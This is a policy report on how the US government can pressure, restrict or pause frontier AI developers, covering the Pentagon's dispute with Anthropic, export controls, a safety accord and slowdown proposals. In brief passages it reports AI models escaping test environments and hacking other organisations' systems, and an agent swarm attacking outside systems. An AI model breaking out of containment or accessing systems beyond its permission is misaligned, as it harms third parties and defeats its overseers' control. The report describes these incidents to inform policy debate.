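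The exemption for open models leaves out the models that are hardest to control after release, a weakness that Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also identified. A company can withdraw a closed model or block a user, but it cannot recall weights that people have copied. The exemption is defensible in that open models are less capable than the best closed ones, and a review of American open models would do nothing about Chinese ones that anyone can download. But in June CAISI put the open-weight GLM-5.2 only four months behind the frontier in cyber tasks. If American open models do as well, an ability that triggers a review in a closed model could appear in an exempt one a few months later.

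The White House was still keeping the framework secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' concern that the secrecy would give the companies involved a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right had also called for publication. Semafor thought the administration had little to hide because its system was not yet developed.

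Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. This reason does not justify hiding which models the review covers or what happens if a model does badly. Ramkumar's sources said companies and the White House could disagree even about which models count as state of the art.

### The accord of 29 September

Many of the summer's accidents happened before a release review would have begun. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta reported similar incidents during testing. A review in the last month before release can measure how well a model hacks, but comes too late to prevent escapes during earlier tests.

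The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does cover training and testing. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it with Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers:

1. Developers monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that it does not break into systems.
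2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This resembles the way banks manage risk, with each layer checking the one before it, but a bank also has a regulator with legal powers. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". It also sets no limit on how fast companies may improve their models, so a company could meet all four commitments without slowing down.

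The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The second and fourth layers could still help if a company's leaders take them seriously. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such warnings would be harder to ignore if they went directly to a board committee.

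Outside checks have weakened in one respect. The government's testing centre, CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after Trump's renaming order. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The public therefore has less independent evidence about the safety of American models and the size of the lead.

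### Is the policy ad hoc?

Supporters of the administration argue that fixed rules would soon be outdated. One of them, speaking after the hacking incidents, told Cybersecurity Dive that officials did not want bureaucrats to define a field whose direction even "the smartest people in the world" could not predict. Avoiding fixed rules also leaves American developers free to keep improving their models while the government learns what to test for. The June memorandum also had support outside the administration. On behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomed the memorandum's updated military policies and its plans to hire more technical staff.

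Tucker reported in August that lawmakers had attacked the strategy as "ad-hoc". They were responding to a policy that had changed direction several times. In the first half of June alone, Trump offered developers a voluntary review, ordered agencies to adopt frontier models without delay, and barred foreigners from two of them. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was leaving Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, objected that the national security memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights (EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026)).

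The lawmakers' description is mostly fair. Companies cannot plan around a secret framework, and Chinese buyers faced three different American policies on the H20 in a single year, though a government can reasonably change its rules as the technology changes. The chip reversals are also the hardest part of Washington's policy to reconcile with its stated aim of widening the lead. The administration has been much more consistent about military adoption, calling for more speed in nearly every document since January 2025.

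Congress can set firmer rules through the annual defence authorisation act, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in a statute. The act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. But negotiators dropped a Senate proposal to make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of the 2027 bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The AI provisions in either version would not bind the Pentagon until both chambers agreed on a text and it became law.

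## What can a government do to a developer that refuses or slows down?

The US government can stop buying from an AI developer, shut it out of defence work and keep foreigners from using its models. Its power to demand a model that the developer will supply only on its own terms is weaker, and it has no tested power to make a developer train a better one. In early 2026 the Trump administration tried to cut Anthropic off from government and defence business after the company refused two military uses of Claude. In June it restricted who could use Anthropic's two newest models. There is no public evidence that any government has ordered a private developer to train faster.

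### Seven powers and their limits

The table covers American law, because most of the leading developers are American.

| Power | Stop a model? | Compel access to an existing model? | Compel training of a better one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | No | Only as the developer agreed | Only if the developer agreed |
| Switching to a competitor | No | No | No, but it rewards rivals |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Only in defence work | No | No |
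| Defense Production Act | Not its purpose | Possibly | Doubtful |
| Export controls | Abroad and for foreign users | No | No |
| Secrecy orders | Can block some publication | No | No |
| Nationalisation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the staff stay |

A contract entitles the government only to what the developer has agreed to supply. Federal contracts usually let an agency cancel at any time if it pays for work already done, but the Pentagon doesn't spend enough on any one developer for the threat of cancellation to give it much leverage. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is less than 1% of the $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September 2026.

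The Pentagon needs no special law to switch to a competitor. The threat to switch is serious when another company has a model that is about as good and accepts the Pentagon's terms. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart in capability, so the Pentagon can usually find such a company.

Congress wrote the supply-chain-risk laws to keep sabotaged equipment out of sensitive computer systems. One of them, section 3252 of Title 10, covers the risk that an "adversary" will subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives similar powers. Neither law stops a company from selling to the public. Designating a developer a supply-chain risk also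 takes its model away from the military, so only the threat of designation can help the Pentagon get access.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Trump used it in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. It might let the Pentagon require a developer to sell it a model that is already on the market. But the act's regulations allow a supplier to reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that its limits on surveillance and weapons are regular terms. The government could reply that Anthropic's terms were negotiable, because the company had already given the Pentagon looser terms than it gave the public.

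An order to train a new model would be harder to defend, because the regulations also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. The president's power to allocate facilities is broader and might cover a developer's data centres, but no court appears to have considered its use for AI training. The act is better suited to helping a willing developer, for example by giving priority to its orders for chips or electrical equipment.

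Export controls are easier to use. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends software or technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without a public rule, and the act exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review. The rules can also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Export controls do not stop a developer from training a model or using it with American staff, and they work poorly against open-weight models because they generally exempt published software.

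Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. In 1978 it imposed such an order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had tried to patent, but the government withdrew the order within months, after protests. An AI developer can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Officials cannot simply classify a private model either, because the classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapon designs are an exception, since the Atomic Energy Act restricts them whoever creates them.

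Nationalisation is the only one of these powers that could do all three things in the table. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A president who wanted to take over an AI developer would probably need a new law, and the Constitution would require fair compensation. Buying OpenAI at its reported valuation of $1.4 trillion would cost more than the United States budgeted for defence in 2026. The government would get the weights and the data centres, but the researchers could resign.

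### From negotiation to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the model. In June 2025, with both limits in place, Claude received the highest level of security approval for unclassified government work.

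That autumn the Pentagon said it would put Claude on GenAI.mil only if Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. Anthropic also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Michael asked the company to trust the military and its principle of lawful use. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

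One of Anthropic's offers seems to have backfired. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that if the military wanted an exception to one of the usage limits, it would have to call the company in real time. They may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael later described it as demanding an "approval role" in military operations. His reaction is understandable, since a commander would not want to call a software company during an attack. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits.

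On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to it.

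Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. A day later the United States attacked Iran, reportedly while still using Claude in Maven.

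Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." This suggests the Pentagon was also using the designation to get better terms.

The episode shows that the threat of losing Pentagon contracts can achieve little against a company with many other customers. The wider blacklist was much more dangerous to Anthropic. The company told the court that the measures could cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence-related clients and several billion dollars in 2026. Customers can react to such a threat well before a judge decides whether it is legal. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency, to another company's model.

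### Two courts, opposite rulings

Hegseth had relied on both supply-chain laws, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under the 2018 act. Anthropic therefore sued in two places on 9 March:

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation and both announcements | 8 April: left the designation in force |
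| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| Latest known position | Ruling still in effect in late September | Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending in November |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. A four-page memo by Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government did not rebut this. Government lawyers then argued that the company might sabotage a future version instead. Lin saw no reason to think Anthropic was more likely to do this than any other AI developer, and noted that officials were still discussing cooperation on Mythos with the company.

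The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The prospect of new red lines is a better argument than the supposed off switch, because the Pentagon needs new models every few months and has to negotiate for each one.

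The main question in the September ruling was whether a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without intending harm. The 2018 act covers actions that "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system in order to "deny" or "disrupt" its operation. Anthropic argued that these words describe hostile acts. The majority gave them neutral meanings, so that to "deny" something means only to decline to allow it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explained that the majority therefore considered Anthropic's actions but ignored its reasons for them. CCIA warned that the decision could turn a defence against foreign spies into a way to coerce suppliers.

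Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). Her reading fits the law's list of verbs better, since sabotage is a hostile act, and the majority's reading would let officials blacklist almost any supplier that enforces a licence. But the majority had a practical point, because a commander who loses the use of a model during an operation faces the same problem whether the supplier acted from malice or principle.

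The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run. The California ruling stops the Pentagon from making military contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Government lawyers had already retreated from that demand, telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other work and could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for national security systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

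On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the ruling survives, any developer that negotiates limits with the Pentagon will know that it could lose all its defence business if it refuses.

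### Who decides on lawful uses?

The Pentagon argues that the president and Congress, whom voters elect, should decide how the country fights, rather than the unelected Dario Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made the argument more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

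Anthropic replied that it agreed the military makes military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It described its limits as statements about what its product can safely do. It also argued that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. For example, officials may lawfully buy some data about Americans from commercial brokers. A few analysts can read only a small part of this data, but a model could combine all of it into a profile of each citizen. A rule of "all lawful uses" would permit anything Congress has not yet forbidden.

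The democratic argument is strong when it concerns who sets policy. A company's view of acceptable surveillance has no public mandate, and its leaders could change it next year. But refusing to sell is not a veto when the buyer can go elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. His argument justifies choosing one of them, which Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to do, but it does not justify punishing Anthropic's civilian customers.

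The argument would be harder to settle if one company had a model that no rival could match, or if every developer refused the same use. The Pentagon could not get what it wanted by switching developers, so the refusal would come close to a veto. But if every developer independently judged its models too unreliable to control weapons, that would also be good evidence that the Pentagon should wait.

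A promise of lawful use is also only as strong as the checks on how the government interprets the law. Government lawyers usually decide what is lawful before an operation, often in secret, and courts may not review the decision for years, if at all. Congress could address both sides' concerns by passing legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model.

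European law would not settle such a dispute either. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so a European developer that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

### Moving the work to other suppliers

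In early March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days, until the beginning of September, to remove Anthropic's products. Michael told reporters that by 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of the month, which would be only a few weeks late. Constantin added that the work on Maven had moved months earlier.

The move shows that a large military can replace a frontier developer even on classified networks. The 90% figure measures only how much work has moved, so the replacements may be better or worse than Claude. Six months is a long time for a department that wants to use new models within 30 days of their release. During that time, the Pentagon depended on a company it had called a threat, and Trump warned Anthropic of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

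Anthropic could not have exploited that dependence by turning Claude off, because it had no access to the models it had delivered. Its bargaining power came from future models, since old ones soon fall behind and a military that wants to stay at the frontier needs the new ones. The Pentagon could reduce this power by keeping several suppliers ready, which would also protect it if one went bankrupt or suffered a serious security breach.

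A developer has the most bargaining power when it has something its competitors lack. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, the NSA kept using Mythos, and in April senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. But this advantage may last only a few months before another American company catches up. A developer that wants lasting limits on military use therefore needs competitors to adopt similar ones, or a law that applies to them all.

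Staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, as did former military leaders and 149 former judges. The docket lists only one outside brief for the Pentagon, which Thayer wrote. OpenAI still signed its agreement with the Pentagon, which gave the Pentagon another supplier on the day it lost Anthropic. Amodei told staff that the safeguards in that agreement were "safety theater".

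### When Washington held two models back

In June the government restricted the use of Anthropic's models instead of demanding more access to them. Within days of Fable 5 going on sale, officials ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* that Anthropic had suspended both models by 13 June.

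An order restricting foreigners' access to a model can cause Americans to lose access too. A developer that sells through the internet knows its customers' email addresses and payment details but usually not their nationality. An American company may also have foreign engineers, and a foreign customer may reach the model through another firm's product. Suspending the model for everyone is the quickest way for the developer to ensure compliance. This probably explains why Anthropic did not just block users abroad, although the company may have had other reasons.

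The suspension was temporary, and by November Anthropic was selling a later Fable model to the public. By then, White House limits also applied to the government's own staff, and parts of the NSA had reportedly lost access to Mythos 5 as a result.

Months of negotiation, threats and lawsuits in the Pentagon's campaign over Claude had not made Anthropic drop either of its two limits, but the export-control order took its newest models off the market within days. A developer that refuses to sell to one customer can still earn money from others, but it cannot easily ignore an order that makes selling to foreigners illegal, because it risks prosecution and may be unable to separate its foreign customers from its American ones.

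Export controls have drawbacks for the government too. Like the voluntary release review, a suspension costs the developer revenue and makes American users wait. It also gives foreign customers a reason to choose a Chinese alternative. Officials who want both a strict export policy and a growing lead therefore have an incentive to keep suspensions short.

The administration objected when Anthropic restricted how the military could use Claude. Four months later, the administration itself restricted who could use Anthropic's models. Both sides accept that some models need limits, but each has defended its own right to set them.

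### Could a government order a better model?

The closest known case to a government ordering a developer to train a model is Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, but that threat concerned access to Claude, which Anthropic had already built. Claude's training may also make it decline some tasks that a contract allows. An order to remove that training would have been close to an order for a new product, but Hegseth dropped the idea before any court could consider it. In the best-known case of officials trying to influence the speed of research directly, they reportedly asked companies to pause work on breaking encryption. A government may have secretly ordered a developer to train faster, but such an order would be hard to hide for long in a company with thousands of employees.

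Such an order would also be difficult to enforce. An inspector can check an order for ventilators by counting them, but nobody can specify in advance what a better model will look like or prove that researchers could have built it sooner. If a court told a reluctant company to start a training run within 30 days, its engineers could comply with a small or badly planned run, and officials would need experts as good as the company's own to detect this. The most capable researchers could also leave for a competitor or a university.

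Paying a willing developer is easier than forcing an unwilling one. A government can offer money, chips, electricity and faster building permits, and it can give contracts to the companies that move quickest. A developer that slows down may then lose customers and staff to its competitors. The government can put most of its pressure on a cautious developer this way, without giving an order that a court could review.

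## Can a developer pause while its government wants speed?

Nothing in American law stops a developer from delaying its next model. Anthropic delayed one in November 2026, two months after President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. But a company that slows down alone does little for safety, because other developers keep going. An industry-wide slowdown would do more, but it would probably need the government's help, and it would reduce the US lead over China more than one company's delay would.

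### Anthropic drops a promise to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised that the company would stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind what those models could do. The promise did not depend on competitors doing the same. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the promise. The company now commits to delaying development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

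Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone. It offered regular public reports on risk in place of the promise.

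Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military uses of Claude that same day. No public evidence links the two events, though the timing looks suspicious. The promise about training did not restrict anything the Pentagon was doing with Claude. Anthropic had probably been rewriting the policy for months, but it had been arguing with the Pentagon for months too. Commercial competition is enough to explain the change.

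### The workers' letter and the September essay

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research.

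The letter's signers asked for American support for an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They were not demanding an immediate slowdown, though the letter is easy to misread that way. At the time, nobody had a reliable way to check whether a distant competitor had slowed its research.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In posts reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The first post had about 172 million views.

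Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In its most specific warning, he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable version of the AI agent swarm that had attacked outside systems that summer could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. But he argued that with the models of 2026, an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

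His plan had three steps, which did not have to come strictly in order: placing outside evaluators in each company, establishing shared safety standards and limits on progress among companies in democracies, and coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, who would check both its training process and its finished models, and report incidents.

Outside evaluators matter most for making the other promises believable, since a competitor has no reason to slow down on trust. Companies that agree to limit progress by holding back their products may break antitrust law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Amodei asked Washington for a waiver, and that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the same day that his company would match Anthropic. Musk agreed too.

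Amodei also argued that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead. This is possible only if China slows down too. In the essay, he therefore asked Washington to stop sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and the rental of chips abroad, as Stan reported.

### "What about China?"

Most officials who opposed a slowdown cited China. Days before Amodei's essay, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. The day after the essay, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins," according to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI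 development*. He accepted that guardrails were possible but named none.

Trump's language soon became harsher, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. The article also reported that European governments had ruled out halting AI, so the companies found little support among American allies. According to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent was milder than Trump or Johnson, saying that AI companies should answer for what they create.

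The Pentagon's Emil Michael had already dismissed Coxon's warning. He told a defence conference on 10 September that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of fears about jobs and human extinction, and that these fears had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026) reports that he expected the free market, cooperation across the industry and contact with the government to reduce the harms. Michael responded more to the fear in the warning than to Coxon's complaint that competition was making companies reckless, since his remedy relied partly on more competition.

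David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that if unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, the companies should do it and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals, and of fearing lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack (Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Sacks was right that each company could slow down alone, but his argument doesn't cover a joint slowdown, for which the companies may well need permission. Fear of lawsuits could also be a good reason for caution.

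Anthropic is in a weak position to object to the argument that the United States must stay ahead of China, because it makes the same argument. Its essay on AI leadership in 2028 says that democracies must lead in developing AI, and The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes Amodei's September warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He and Trump disagree mainly about how much of its lead the country can safely give up.

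Washington evidently accepts some delays, including ones it causes. In June, an administration order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a couple of weeks. According to Garekar, the reason was a fear that users could get around the models' cyber safeguards.

### What Anthropic held back

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei described several delays at once:

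| What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |
| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | While it tested the model and strengthened monitoring |
| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment |

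A pause in releasing a model is easy to confuse with a pause in pretraining. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a release delay, but the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, is about pretraining. The distinction matters to a security agency, which can still get a finished model during a release pause but cannot use one that Anthropic has not trained.

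Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the training delay. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the next model's alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports a finding that supports him. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks as it made in 12 weeks the year before.

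Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though possibly for other reasons. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since the company might have just finished a pretraining run and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Outsiders cannot rule this out, but the evaluators now working inside Anthropic, from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, could check this if the company lets them see its earlier training plans.

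Amodei's essay also proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and some way to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. The speed limit would turn Anthropic's 14 days into a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every company, which an agency could extend. To control the overall pace, Amodei considered capping the computing power companies use for AI research. He preferred to let the government block models above certain capability levels until their safeguards caught up, because this would give developers a reason to build the safeguards.

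### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

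Such an agreement needs a measure that every company can apply, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the agreement would set a score that no company could go below without showing its safeguards.

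In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI. He also objected that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. That stage can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

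Unlike Anthropic's delay, an agreed limit would still prevent other American companies from overtaking the first one to stop, because they would all have to stop at the same point. Neither proposal binds a Chinese developer.

### How much of the lead do six weeks cost?

Suppose the American lead is 26 weeks. If Anthropic alone holds that lead and stops for six weeks while Chinese developers advance independently, the lead shrinks by 23%, to 20 weeks.

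Two things can make the loss smaller. Another American company may be close behind, in which case it takes over the frontier during the delay. Chinese developers may also learn by copying American models, so that they slow down too. A simple formula covers both:

lead lost = (the delay or the gap to the next American company, whichever is shorter) × (1 − *c*)

Here *c* is the number of weeks that China loses for every week the American frontier loses. If China copies nothing, *c* is 0. The table applies the formula to a six-week delay:

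| Case | Lead lost | Share of 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No close American competitor, no copying | 6 weeks | 23% |
| No close American competitor, *c* = 0.5 | 3 weeks | 12% |
| American competitor four weeks behind, no copying | 4 weeks | 15% |
| American competitor level | None | 0% |

Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes the smaller losses plausible. "A few months" could still be longer than six weeks, so the 23% figure remains possible. The percentage also depends on which lead one measures. CAISI put one Chinese model only four months behind in cyber tasks, and six weeks would be about 35% of that lead. Six weeks would be about 12% of a 12-month lead, the longest that Amodei thought usual.

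All these figures are based on the assumption that a six-week delay in pretraining sets the whole company back six weeks. The actual setback is probably shorter, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving existing models and preparing the next one.

The same formula poses a problem for the case for coordination. If all American companies slow down together for six weeks, no domestic competitor fills the gap, and the country loses the full six weeks of its lead, or three if *c* is 0.5. The kind of slowdown that would do most for safety also shortens the lead the most. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the purpose of a lead is to give the leader time for safety, but an official who wants to use the lead against China will see that time as a loss.

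### Why one forecast puts the delay at two or three days

The AI Futures Project's figure for the same decision was much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the group's model. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect.

This figure measures the change in the date when AI becomes dangerous, not the distance between the United States and China. Anthropic has delayed one training run without stopping its research, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. The company could then recover most of the lost time before its models reach the dangerous level.

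Both figures can therefore be right. In January the American frontier might be several weeks behind where it would have been, and a year later the difference might have almost disappeared. The possible 23% loss would then be mostly temporary. It would matter to an agency that wanted the new model for an operation that winter, and much less to one planning for 2028. By the same reasoning, the delay gives the world very little extra time to prepare, so its value has to come from better-guarded weights and a better-aligned model.

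Lifland expected the 14-day rule, though it looks like a smaller concession, to have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it for as long as AI was speeding up AI research. It would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, even on the generous assumption that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

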